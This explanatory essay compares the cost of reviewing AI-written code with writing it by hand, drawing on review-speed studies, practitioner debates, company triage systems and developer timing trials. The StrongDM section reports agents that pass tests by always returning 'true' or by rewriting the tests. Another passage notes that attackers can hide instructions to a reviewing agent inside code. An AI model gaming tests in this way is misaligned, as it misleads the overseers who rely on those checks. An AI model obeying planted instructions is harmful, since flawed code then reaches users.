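# Reviewing AI-written code: what it costs compared with writing the code, and the security risk of skipping it

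## How code is reviewed and how the cost of review is measured

In code review, someone, usually not the author, checks a proposed change to a program before it reaches users. Companies have practised it formally since the 1970s. Review takes skilled people's time, but when people wrote all code by hand, that time stayed roughly in proportion to the time spent writing, because a developer who spent a day on a change gave a colleague one day's worth of code to read. This is no longer true with coding agents, which are language models that read a codebase, edit files and run commands and tests by themselves to complete a programming task. An agent can write in minutes a change that a person may need hours to check. Teams that use agents have to decide how much of the output to read, and how much security risk to accept on the part they leave unread.

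### From prompt to release

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers download old invoices. A developer types the request. The agent searches the codebase for where the shop stores invoices, writes a new page and the code behind it, adds a few tests, runs them and fixes what fails. It then opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes submitted for review before they join the shared codebase.

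Before people review a change, a server builds the program with the change included and runs automated tests, each of which gives the program an input and compares the result with the expected one. Static analysis tools also inspect the code, without running it, for known kinds of fault, such as a password left in the text. These checks were routine well before agents arrived. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on projects hosted on GitHub, which found that over 90% had set up automated builds and tests and 75% required human review of every contribution.

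Then a person reads the change. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, divide this work into four stages. The reviewer works out what the change is for, inspects it, discusses it with the author (who revises it), and decides whether to merge the pull request into the shared codebase. After the merge, the team deploys the new version to the servers that customers use.

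If the invoice page takes the invoice number from the web address and never checks that the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer, anyone can read a stranger's invoice by changing the number. The agent's tests still pass, because each one logs in as a customer and fetches that customer's own invoice. Static analysis may miss the flaw, because each line is legitimate by itself and the shop's rule about who may see what isn't written down. A reviewer who knows the shop and asks whose invoice is being shown could find the flaw in a minute, but one who skims the code will probably miss it.

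Much of the calendar time between prompt and release is waiting. Pickup time is how long a pull request waits before a reviewer starts on it. In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*, Avery Pennarun (2026), chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, gives the rule of thumb that every layer of approval makes a process ten times slower, though he knows of no theoretical basis for that factor. In his example, a half-hour bug fix takes five hours once a colleague has to review it, and he says almost all of the extra time is waiting. Pickup time delays a release but takes up little of anyone's working day, so it should be measured separately from the hours people spend reading and repairing code.

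### What review is for

Teams review code to find defects, including security flaws. Kamalı and colleagues describe how teams also use review to enforce coding standards, train junior developers and spread knowledge of how a system fits together. Approval also makes a named person accountable for the change. These aims call for different amounts of attention. A reviewer can read quickly to keep up with a colleague's work, but a quick read is no use for finding a missing ownership check.

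Edward Yang (ezyang, 2025) treats review mainly as a way for people to reach agreement. Before a colleague reviews an AI-written change, he says, the submitter should have the agent fix mechanical faults, so that the colleague can spend time on matters two people have to agree on, such as a rule that must hold across the whole system. The submitter should also explain how the new code works and what a reader needs to know about the existing system to follow it.

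Programmers used to get that explanation more or less automatically. A programmer who works by hand on unfamiliar code has to understand it before changing it, and Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, calls this a built-in control gate of human-only development. An agent lets the programmer change the code without first understanding it. The first reviewer is often the person who wrote the prompt, who knows what the feature is for but may not know why the agent chose one design over another or why it left out a check.

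Asking the agent to explain its code is only a partial remedy. Heander and colleagues warn that the explanation may be a confabulation, a plausible story made up after the fact. They add that reviewers can learn a colleague's weak spots over the years, but a model's are harder to learn because its competence is uneven and partly random. AI-written changes also tend to be larger, and their risky lines look as polished as the trivial ones. This surface plausibility can hide errors. When the researchers asked 17 practitioners to sort their complaints about such reviews and vote on which were dangerous, 12 of the 17 "dangerous" votes went to complaints about trust. The group was small and chosen for its experience with this work, so the vote is evidence of what worries practitioners but weak evidence of how many flaws they miss.

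### The review ratio and the break-even point

In March 2026, users of the discussion site Hacker News argued over Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). One of them, cobolcomesback, writing as an Amazon employee, disputed the story's account of the new rule. Another, happytoexplain, objected to senior sign-off itself, arguing that a senior engineer needs nearly as long to check code closely enough as it would take to write it. marginalia_nu replied that developers should spend "something like 5-15X the time the model takes" on reviewing a feature and making the model fix its errors and inefficiencies.

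That multiple, the review ratio, is the human time spent reviewing and correcting a change divided by the time the model took to write it. The range of 5 to 15 is a rule of thumb from one practitioner, marginalia_nu, and isn't based on a log of tasks or a sample of projects. marginalia_nu was describing expert reviewers, who should preferably watch the agent while it works, and considered unchecked output much worse in large codebases than in small new ones.

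Another user asked whether agents save any time at that ratio. In reply, marginalia_nu said it was "probably a wash" for fairly straightforward changes, but that agents could still help with tedious chores and, oddly, with trickier jobs, where a first draft gives the developer something to refine.

The ratio cannot settle the question, because its denominator is machine time. Suppose a review takes an hour and the agent needed 12 minutes to write the change. The ratio is 5. A faster model then writes the same change in 3 minutes and the review still takes an hour. The ratio has jumped to 20, yet the developer has lost nothing and waits nine minutes less. What matters is the comparison with hand-writing time, the time a competent developer would need to write and check the same change without AI. An agent saves time only if

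*agent time the person must wait for + review and repair time < hand-writing time.*

If the developer waits for all of the earlier 12-minute run, and time spent on the prompt is not counted, ratios of 5 to 15 mean one to three hours of human work after the run.

| Review ratio | Waiting, review and repair | If hand-writing takes 6 hours | If hand-writing takes 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 h 12 min | saves 4 h 48 min | saves 48 min |
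| 10 | 2 h 12 min | saves 3 h 48 min | loses 12 min |
| 15 | 3 h 12 min | saves 2 h 48 min | loses 1 h 12 min |

On the six-hour job, the agent saves time across the whole range. On the two-hour job, it roughly breaks even in the middle of the range and clearly loses time at the top. For a developer who waits out the run, the break-even ratio of review time to agent time is hand-writing time divided by agent time, minus one, which is 29 for the six-hour job and 9 for the two-hour one. Pennarun gives an example that breaks even exactly, in which an agent codes a 30-minute fix in 3 minutes and the developer spends 27 minutes going over it with the agent.

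If happytoexplain is right and proper review takes about as long as writing, no increase in model speed gets a team past break-even. Some practitioners report large time savings. *Agents code reviews and the bottleneck shift oh my* (2026), by a developer of the RavenDB database, describes a feature estimated at a month of senior work that the team finished with an agent in two days, and another estimated at three months that took about a week. Nobody built either feature by hand, so the manual times are only estimates, and the team had chosen fairly self-contained work. Only timed measurements of developers can show on which side of break-even most tasks fall.

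The calculation also has to include everyone's time. One reply to marginalia_nu pointed out that the person whose name is on the task saves time while the reviewer loses it. A developer who skips the 27 minutes and passes unread code to a colleague may not save the team any time overall.

### How fast people can read code

Long before AI agents, researchers and companies tried to find out how quickly a person can read code and still notice its defects. Their figures come from human-written code, some of it half a century old, but people still rely on them when arguing about AI-written code.

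The oldest figures on the cost of review come from IBM. Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described a formal procedure for a team of about four: a trained moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. Each member first studied the code alone, and then the team went through it together while one of them paraphrased every piece of logic aloud. For systems code, Fagan gave rates of 125 lines an hour for the individual study and 150 for the meeting. He advised holding at most two sessions a day, each no longer than two hours, because teams found fewer errors as they tired. The whole process took 90 to 100 person-hours, apparently per thousand lines. Application code went faster. At the insurer Aetna, a team inspecting a business program written in COBOL covered 709 lines an hour in preparation and 539 in the meeting.

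Fagan also defined error detection efficiency, the percentage of a product's existing errors that an inspection finds. Any judgement of review depends on this measure, more generally called the catch rate, which is the share of the flaws in a change that checking finds before release. In the Aetna program, inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand lines, testing by the programmers found another 8, and no more turned up in acceptance testing or six months of use, which gives a catch rate of 82%. The true figure may be lower, because the total leaves out errors that nobody has found yet. Fagan cautioned that his IBM results were illustrations and could not represent every situation.

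The figure of about 400 lines an hour comes from SmartBear, a company that sold review software. It studied a team of fifty developers at Cisco for ten months ending in May 2006. The team reviewed every change before it entered the codebase, for a total of 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines. In AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear advised reviewers to take 200 lines at a time, never more than 400, and to go no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concluded that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Developers call approving a change without examining it "rubber-stamping." The one-hour limit on sessions is based partly on the time needed to review 400 lines at 400 lines an hour, and partly on the general observation that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes.

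*Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a post on Mike Conley's blog, describes several weaknesses in the study. The developers used SmartBear's own product. The defect counts come from a random sample of 300 reviews, 61% of which found no defects. A "defect" was any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a change made purely for taste could count. The study had no control group, and reviewers spent widely different amounts of time on the same code. Nobody knew how many defects the code actually contained, so a low count could mean either a careless reviewer or good code.

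Reviewers found defects at a fairly steady rate of around 15 an hour, whatever the size of the change, which helps to explain the speed limit. If that rate holds, a reviewer who covers twice as many lines in an hour finds half as many defects per line.

Better-controlled work supports even slower reading. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed records from developers who reviewed their own work under a disciplined personal routine. Review speed affected how many defects they removed, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers found somewhat more than half of the defects in code. In *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), engineers at Bell Labs used several hundred inspections to relate effort per thousand lines to effectiveness, and derived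 recommended reading rates from the result.

At 400 lines an hour, reading a 1,000-line change that an agent wrote in five minutes takes two and a half hours, spread over three sessions. The review ratio is then 30, not counting repairs. At 200 lines an hour, the reading takes five hours and the ratio is 60. The rule of 5 to 15 would allow between 25 and 75 minutes, or 800 to 2,400 lines an hour. Most of that range consists of speeds that SmartBear attributed to reviewers who weren't looking at the code. Either the rule does not apply to large, fast changes, or people who follow it are reading much of the code lightly. Even with five hours of reading, a developer who would have needed three days to write those lines by hand saves a lot of time.

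Depierre (2026), in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, uses the same limits to estimate the most code that agents can deliver. A senior developer needs an hour of close attention to review 400 lines, and nobody can keep that up for many hours a day. His best case is a few thousand reviewed lines per developer per day, and his realistic case is under a thousand, including tests and configuration files. He guessed the number of hours a day, since he found no research on how long reviewers need to recover between sessions. The limit also matters only where a developer would otherwise have written about that much by hand. His stronger point is that all these speeds are for people reading other people's code, and a model's code may be harder to read.

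In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco data, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those reviews. SmartBear examined a sample and concluded that writing the notes had led authors to find their own mistakes first. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* leans towards the opposite explanation, that confident notes make the reviewer less inclined to object. If so, the fluent descriptions that agents can attach to every pull request could make review feel easier while reviewers catch fewer defects.

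### From reading time to released flaws

What reaches users depends on how much code a team ships as well as on how well it checks:

*flaws released = number of changes × flaws per change × (1 − catch rate).*

The round numbers in the table below are invented to show how the terms interact. A team merges 100 changes a month with one flaw in every two changes, and its checks catch 60% of the flaws. Then it adopts agents and merges three times as many changes of the same size and quality.

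| Situation | Changes | Flaws per change | Catch rate | Flaws released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 0.5 | 60% | 20 |
| Triple volume, equally careful checking | 300 | 0.5 | 60% | 60 |
| Triple volume, hurried checking | 300 | 0.5 | 40% | 90 |
| Triple volume, no extra review hours, fixed number of flaws found per hour | 300 | 0.5 | 20% | 120 |

In the second row, the agent's code is no worse than the old code and the reviewers are as careful as before, but three times as many flaws are released. The last row uses the steady hourly rate from Cisco, so the team still finds 30 flaws a month, though there are now 150 to find. To get back to 20 released flaws at the higher volume, the team would need to catch about 87% of flaws or, with hurried checking, start with code that has about one flaw in every nine changes. The formula treats all flaws equally, so a misaligned button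 counts as much as the invoice leak. A team that cares about security would have to run the formula separately for dangerous flaws.

The catch rate in the formula covers tests, static analysis and human reading together. Multiplying the checks' individual miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if the checks are independent. If two independent checks each catch 90% of flaws, only one flaw in a hundred gets past both. Pennarun uses this calculation to explain why factories keep adding inspectors, then explains why it fails in practice. The first team relaxes because a second team will check after it, and the second has little reason to look hard, since exposing what the first team missed could get friends fired. Checks on code can also miss the same flaw without anyone relaxing. The agent whose code did not check who owned the invoice it served also wrote the tests, and they did not check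 ownership either.

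## Four views on how much human review AI-written code needs

People who build software disagree about how much of an agent's code a person must read. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, sampled 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026. They used a language model to label what each one said about review, then used the labels to build a map of 67 causal claims by hand. They settled on the direction of the effect for 64 of these, such as the claims that a heavier load makes reviewers read less closely and that polished code makes them less wary. Practitioners disagree on the other three, which are whether fully automated review makes code better or worse, whether it makes code more or less secure, and whether a formal review policy speeds up or delays releases. The map shows what people argue, which may differ from what happened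 to their code, and the researchers warn that it over-represents early adopters and vendors.

Most people in this debate take one of four positions. Some think an expert must read everything an agent writes. Others think AI-written code is not worth having even if people review it. A third group would end human review altogether, and a fourth would match the amount of checking to the harm a faulty change could do.

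### An expert must read all of it

marginalia_nu, who proposed spending 5 to 15 times the model's working time on review, thinks expert reading is almost the only thing that makes AI-written code viable. Without it, a model that lacks the bigger picture writes poor code perhaps a hundred times as fast as a person. An expert who catches the errors and makes the model fix them usually gets a correct, high-quality change. marginalia_nu calls it "a bit sketchy" to start reviewing only after the model has finished.

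Others in the same Hacker News discussion gave more reasons. hard24 pointed out that people who write code by hand also check it as they go. sarchertech argued that no written specification or set of tests has come close to describing everything a sizeable program does. An agent adding one feature can therefore change behaviour that nobody wrote down, and if nobody reads the code, users discover the change when something they relied on stops working. bonesss added that once colleagues or customers have to talk about a bug, resolving it costs tens to hundreds of times as much as writing the code did, so writing faster doesn't make up for extra mistakes.

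rectang disagreed, and said that an engineer who knows how to work with a model can produce code that needs only light review. The engineer works in small steps, tells the model to make minimal changes, thinks through how the code could fail, builds in checks for those failures, and writes tests that exercise every path. In one case rectang was using an unfamiliar web framework and knew that the code needed a nonce check, which uses a one-time value to stop attackers from replaying or forging requests. The model wrote the check, and rectang then looked through the framework's documentation for the code it had used.

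marginalia_nu answered that by the time the steps are small enough to avoid serious problems, "you really might as well write the code yourself." rectang reported being much faster with the method, especially in unfamiliar domains. marginalia_nu attributed this to Gell-Mann amnesia, the habit of noticing a source's errors on familiar subjects and then trusting it on unfamiliar ones. In marginalia_nu's view, the model makes mistakes just as often in the unfamiliar domain, but the engineer can't see them. rectang accepted that such code would have bugs and said that hand-written code would too.

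marginalia_nu's remaining worry was structure. Models add needless layers and fail to reuse code that already exists, and the harder a codebase is to navigate, the more faults they introduce. People usually notice when a design is going wrong, while a model keeps building on it. rectang had dealt with this through a standing instruction to make the smallest possible change and leave existing code alone unless asked.

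Even rectang's method needs an expert, and rectang admitted that this may make it uneconomic. Another user, UncleMeat, doubted that the supply of experts would last, because people become expert in a codebase by writing it. Agarwal and colleagues found that many practitioners described a similar loop, in which shallow reading leaves developers without a working picture of the code, which makes them worse at reviewing the next change. ezyang says people should keep reviewing each other's work because models have no memory of a system from one run to the next, so the people on the team have to maintain a shared idea of what the system should do.

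### Reading cannot rescue AI-written code

Many users of coding models compare them to interns, who are eager and often wrong, and conclude that developers should review the models' work as they would an intern's. Depierre accepts the comparison but argues that the advice fails.

Depierre thinks the light, informal review that most companies practise is not enough. According to research, it mainly spreads knowledge and enforces surface rules, but complicated code needs much closer reading when its author could be wrong anywhere in it. Given the limits on reading speed described earlier, he allows a developer between 10 and 40 one-hour review sessions a week, which draw on the same concentration as meetings, design work and emergencies.

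A better model doesn't raise this cap on output, because a person still needs an hour to properly check four hundred lines, whether they contain ten defects or none. Depierre leaves out the time needed to fix the defects a reviewer finds, which would lower the cap further.

He also doubts that human review is effective, citing tentative evidence that reviewers find fewer defects in a model's code than in a colleague's, while feeling surer that they found them all. He is exasperated that enthusiasts recommend models for shell scripts, the short programs that automate work on a computer. These are some of the hardest programs to review, because a misplaced punctuation mark can be harmless or can wipe the machine.

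Depierre says two kinds of evidence would change his mind. One is research, repeated enough times to trust the result, on how many defects people find in model-written code, how fast they find them and how much they can review in a day. The other is proof that reviewing a model's code is a different kind of task, to which the old limits don't apply.

He wrote the piece nearly a year before publishing it in July 2026, so the model he calls an unreliable intern is older than the ones developers now use. The cap still applies to newer models, but only if somebody has to read every line, and people who want to end human review reject that requirement.

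### Human review should end

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents have become good enough to make human review redundant for most changes. He draws on earlier studies and ran no new experiment. Part of his evidence is that the best systems' success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in popular Python projects, rose from under 2% to over 70% in roughly two years.

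He considers each goal of review in turn, starting with defects. People catch surface problems, he says, but are unreliable on deep errors of logic, and he cites a study of Microsoft by Czerwonka and colleagues that concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs." A human reviewer mostly reads the changed lines, while an agent can read the full file, the tests, each function's history and the documentation together, then write a fix and rerun the tests. Automatic formatters already handle much of a team's style, and agents can extend this to naming and idiom. To share knowledge, an agent can write an explanation and update the documentation at every merge, whereas a busy colleague leaves a few remarks. Monperrus concedes that teams would lose informal conversation, and suggests replacing it with pair programming and mentoring.

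He considers the common arrangement, in which an agent writes code and a person must approve it, a dead end for two reasons. First, the approval gives false assurance. A model can produce hundreds of lines that look consistent but contain subtle errors that are hard to see when reading on a screen. The reviewer approves the code because it looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny would take too long. Second, as agents write faster, the review queue grows and people read more hurriedly.

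Monperrus's economic argument weighs the time human review takes against the additional defects it catches. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for a response. The benefit is limited to defects that a person would catch and an agent would miss. As agents improve, there are fewer of these defects, but human review takes just as long. Monperrus believes the time spent already outweighs the benefit.

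He answers five objections:

- Models miss defects and approve anyway. He would have several independent agents review each change and require them to agree, and train them to abstain when unsure.
- The model that wrote a vulnerability may also overlook it. He would give security approval to models specialised in finding vulnerabilities.
- An attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent inside the code. Monperrus grants that nobody has fully solved this, and that human reviewers don't have the weakness.
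- Judging a system's overall design takes a person. He replies that design documents and separate design reviews are the place for that, since reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on surface matters anyway.
- Someone must answer for ethical consequences. He assigns this to the people who set requirements and monitor the released product.

Even so, Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. He would end mandatory human review of everything else, which he believes is the vast majority of changes.

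In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*, Avery Pennarun argues for fewer reviews because writing code faster doesn't shorten the wait for review. He imagines a developer and an agent finishing a project in two hours that would normally take a week. The project is too big to review at once, so the developer splits it into chunks, each with its own five-hour review cycle. Then someone asks for the missing design document and calls a meeting about it, so the project still takes a week.

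Yet Pennarun insists that a team can't just stop reviewing. He describes developers whose prototype fills up with bugs. They ask the model for fixes, which cause as many bugs as they cure, then add an AI reviewer and end up building software to manage their agents. His preferred example is the car maker Toyota, which applied the ideas of the quality expert W. Edwards Deming. Toyota removed the final inspection phase and gave every worker a button to stop the production line on seeing a defect. American manufacturers installed the same buttons, but their workers never pressed them because they were afraid of being fired.

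In software, this means treating every mistake as a fault in the system that allowed it. Pennarun says a reviewer's real job is to make each type of review comment permanently unnecessary. Go programmers, for example, used to argue about spacing in reviews until someone wrote a tool that formats all Go code the same way. He would start with small components, built by small teams that trust one another and have clear agreements about what each part must do. Teams that use a well-made component can then drop some of their own checks.

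### Teams that ship code nobody has read

Some developers have already stopped reading code and moved the human work to an earlier stage. Ankit Jain describes the general scheme in *How to Kill the Code Review*. Before an agent starts, people review the specification and write the acceptance criteria, the conditions the finished software must meet. Several agents then attempt the task, automatic checks compare the results with the criteria, and a separate agent tries to break the best attempt. Each agent can touch only the files its task needs, and a person reviews any change to login code, database structure or outside libraries. Jain runs Aviator, which sells tools to engineering teams that use AI. A reader of his essay objected that writing a complete specification is harder than writing the code.

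*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes the most radical example, a three-person team at StrongDM formed in July 2025. The team's two rules are that people must not write or review code. Ordinary tests soon proved inadequate because an agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true," or could rewrite a test stored in the codebase to match the code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and kept many of them outside the codebase. A language model judges the runs, and the team measures "satisfaction," the share of all observed runs through all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

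To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build working imitations of the services its product connects to, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, noted in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) that the product managed users' access permissions, which is among the last kinds of software one would expect people to ship without reading the code. He compared the hidden scenarios to hiring an outside testing team. He was less enthusiastic about the cost. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use, or $20,000 a month by Willison's estimate. McCarthy publishes no defect or incident figures, so his account explains the method but doesn't show how well it works.

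Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta, works alone and ships about 40 pull requests a day, largely without reviewing them. According to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026), Chen writes detailed plans, runs 20 to 30 agents to carry them out, and uses an automated gate to check the code before it merges. He steps in when an agent gets stuck.

In open-source work, such teams seem to be going against the trend. Agarwal and colleagues studied public GitHub projects and found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, which is about the rate for human-written ones. But much of that review was not independent, because for 40% of agent-written changes, only the developer who had run the agent examined the code.

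### Checking should follow risk

Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, rejects both universal human reading and universal automation. If a person reads every line, a team can ship only as much as people can read. If one model approves what another wrote, it is unclear what independent evidence remains. Bhati would require different evidence for different changes, and proposes counting a change as finished output only when

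*it passes every check that its risk class requires.*

A single failure brings the count for that change to zero, however much code the agent wrote. A documentation edit may face two checks and a payment change eight. A central system would assign each task to a class, choose the model and the budget, record the evidence, and adjust its rules when released changes cause trouble. In choosing how to carry out a task, it would maximise

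*expected value − λ × cost − μ × expected loss from failure − ν × human attention.*

Each organisation sets its own values for the three weights. A bank would give μ, the weight on failures, a high value, while a firm short of senior engineers would raise ν. Some security rules apply whatever the sum is.

Bhati also defines a "verification tax," the cost of automated checks, review, security work and repairs divided by the cost of generating the code. Like the review ratio, it rises whenever generation gets cheaper. Bhati warns against trying to minimise it, because a team could lower it by skipping tests. Nobody has yet tested these proposals in practice.

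Osmani bases the depth of review on what happens if the change breaks (its "blast radius"), how long the code will live, and how many people need to understand it. In his view, a lone developer with no users can put off review if the tests are real, but a team that maintains an old system for many customers cannot. He wants teams to sort changes by risk, regardless of whether a person or an agent wrote them. He also wants a human to own every merge, because a model cannot be called on to answer for a failure and he expects models that review each other's work to share many blind spots.

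This policy is called risk-tiered review. The online shop from the previous section could apply it to three changes as follows, using layers like those Osmani and Bhati describe. The times are invented.

| Change | Automatic checks | Human reading |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a command in the setup guide | Build, AI review | None before the merge |
| Let customers sort their orders by date | Build, tests, static analysis, AI review | One colleague, 30 minutes |
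| Keep customers logged in for 30 days | All of these, plus a second and different AI reviewer, a scan for leaked passwords and unsafe libraries, and release to a few customers first | The engineer who owns the login system and a security specialist, 2 hours in total |

A mistake in the guide wastes a few minutes of a developer's time, and anyone who spots it can correct it. A mistake in the sorting feature can annoy customers, so a colleague checks that it works as customers expect. A mistake in the login change could give a thief with a stolen laptop access to an account for a month. Its reviewers have to check whether changing a password ends every open session, which no test covers unless somebody thought to write one.

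Suppose 50 of the shop's 100 monthly changes resemble the first, 40 the second and 10 the third. Spending half an hour reading each change would take 50 hours. The tiered policy takes 40 hours and gives each login-type change four times as much reading time.

The saving depends on sorting the changes correctly. The invoice page that showed customers each other's invoices would have looked like an ordinary new page with a download button. In the middle tier, it would have passed every automatic check, and one colleague would have had half an hour to notice the missing ownership rule.

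### How companies sort their changes

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, by the web-hosting company Vercel, describes a system in which a language model reads each pull request, must quote the lines it relies on, and then rates the change as high or low risk. Changes to login, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity count as high risk and need a person's approval. Changes to styling, documentation, tests and features that are still switched off count as low risk. Whatever the model's rating, a person must review any change that affects more than 100 files or certain protected parts of the code.

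Vercel prefers false alarms, since they lead only to an unnecessary review. Even so, the model rated 8% of security changes as low risk, though the protected-code rule may still have sent some of those to a person. During the trial, 671 low-risk changes skipped review, and the company reverted none of them. It reverted 2 of 513 comparable changes that people did review. At that rate, only two or three of the 671 would have been reverted, so zero is consistent with equal safety but can't establish it. Vercel also reverts a change only if someone notices a problem, and a security hole may go unnoticed for a long time. Vercel argues that it lost little by skipping these reviews, because people had approved over half of its earlier pull requests without comment. Large high-risk changes now wait 9 hours for a first review, down from almost 25.

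*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. A statistical model estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident. An AI reviewer must then classify every part of the change as a known safe type, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If any check fails, a person reviews the change. Contrary to Osmani's advice, Meta sorts changes first by who or what wrote them. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify, compared with up to 50% of changes from automated jobs with a clean record. Changes that went through the system caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them at one-third the rate. Because the system selects changes that look safe, much of that difference would appear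 even if its review added nothing.

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of changes at this customer-service software company pass without a human reviewer. Separate agents check whether each change is logically sound, safe and consistent with its stated purpose. The system refuses large changes, which pushes engineers to submit small ones. The engineer who ships a change must watch it go live and be ready to undo it. Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39% of human-written ones, but it doesn't say whether the two groups did equally difficult work.

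Uber and Salesforce use automation mainly to direct human attention. Uber engineer Uday Kiran Medisetty says agents account for more than 70% of the company's pull requests. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, describes an Uber tool that assigns reviewers, estimates the impact of each change and prompts developers to look harder at risky ones. *Building uReview, Uber's Multi-Agent Code Review Engine* (Bond and Ketkar, 2026) describes the shared service behind the tool, which sends changes to different AI reviewers and filters out duplicate or trivial comments. Engineers elsewhere have told Orosz that some colleagues now approve any change on which the AI reviewer has no real comments. A team can fall into this habit even while its official policy requires human review.

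Salesforce noticed a similar problem as its code volume grew by about 30%. Pull requests regularly exceeded 1,000 lines, yet review time for the largest ones levelled off or fell. In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Appajodu and Boyapati took this as a sign that reviewers had stopped engaging with these large pull requests. The company built a system that groups the scattered parts of a change by purpose, so that a reviewer sees, for example, a new login rule together with the screen that uses it. The system also points out security-sensitive parts and explains each warning, but people still make the decision.

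Smaller firms use simpler rules. Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* describes a policy that always requires human review for changes to data models and to the interfaces other programs use, because these are the hardest to undo. The policy lets the code's author decide about most other logic. Benjamin Stark reports that at the software company Ona, an AI review is enough for low-risk changes, though a person still merges them. The median wait for a first approval there dropped from 2 hours 49 minutes to under 5 minutes.

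### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement concerns things researchers can measure, such as how long review takes. marginalia_nu and rectang differ on whether guiding and checking a model is faster than writing the code, and Depierre's cap matters only to teams whose agents produce more code than people can read closely.

How much review is needed also depends on how insecure AI-written code is before anyone checks it. If dangerous flaws are rare, or concentrated in recognisable places such as login code, sorting code by risk will direct reviewers to most of them. If they are common in ordinary features such as an invoice page, many will be released under that policy.

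Expert review is worthwhile only if human reviewers catch the flaws that matter. Monperrus and Depierre both doubt that they do, but Monperrus would remove the human reviewer, while Depierre sees little reason to use AI to write the code.

Jain's scheme, rectang's method and StrongDM all rely on tests to replace at least part of that reading. Whether tests can do this depends on how much of a program's correct behaviour people write down in advance. Monperrus also relies on AI reviewers to catch what the writing agent missed, but Osmani expects the reviewers and the writing agent to share some blind spots.

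The last question is what happens when nobody reviews the code. Reverts are a poor measure of this, so it is better to look at the breaches, outages and repair bills of people who released AI-written code without reading it.

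## Does checking AI-written code take longer than writing it?

"Review time" can mean several different things. Suppose a developer opens a pull request for the shop's invoice page at 10 on Monday morning. A colleague opens it at 2 on Tuesday afternoon, reads for 40 minutes and asks for two corrections, which the developer makes that evening. On Wednesday the colleague reads the new version for 15 minutes, approves it and merges it at noon.

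The pull request waited 28 hours for review to start and was merged 22 hours after that. Reading the code took 55 minutes. Software that logs pull request events can measure the first two intervals but not the reading time, because it doesn't record when anybody was reading. A comparison with the time needed to write the code by hand should count only the 55 minutes and the developer's own time spent on prompting, checking and repairs.

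### Timing developers with and without AI

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice timed developers at work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet models.

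Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so a two-hour job would take about 2 hours 23 minutes. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The trial comes close to testing the break-even condition from the first section, but only for the developer who made the change. Developers reported all their working time on a task, including revisions after a colleague's review. That total excludes the wait for the review and the colleague's reading time.

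The researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to find out where the time went. In 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the model's output, or roughly 13 minutes of that 2-hour-23-minute job, and another 4% waiting for the model. Reviewing therefore took a little over twice as long as waiting, well below marginalia_nu's range of 5 to 15 times. The comparison is loose because these developers still wrote part of the code themselves and could do other things while the model ran.

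The 9% probably understates the time spent checking, since the researchers counted testing and debugging separately. Developers also accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, so they threw away much of what they had checked. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and writing the code by hand.

AI slowed developers down more on tasks they knew well. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points in saving and sharing code) for the first time, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. This fits rectang's claim that models help most with unfamiliar work. It doesn't show whether marginalia_nu is right to object that developers doing unfamiliar work miss the model's mistakes, because a developer who overlooks an error also finishes sooner. Becker and colleagues cautioned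 that results could differ for small new projects, less familiar code and later models.

### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The results that METR (2026) published in February pointed towards a gain:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
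|---|---|---|
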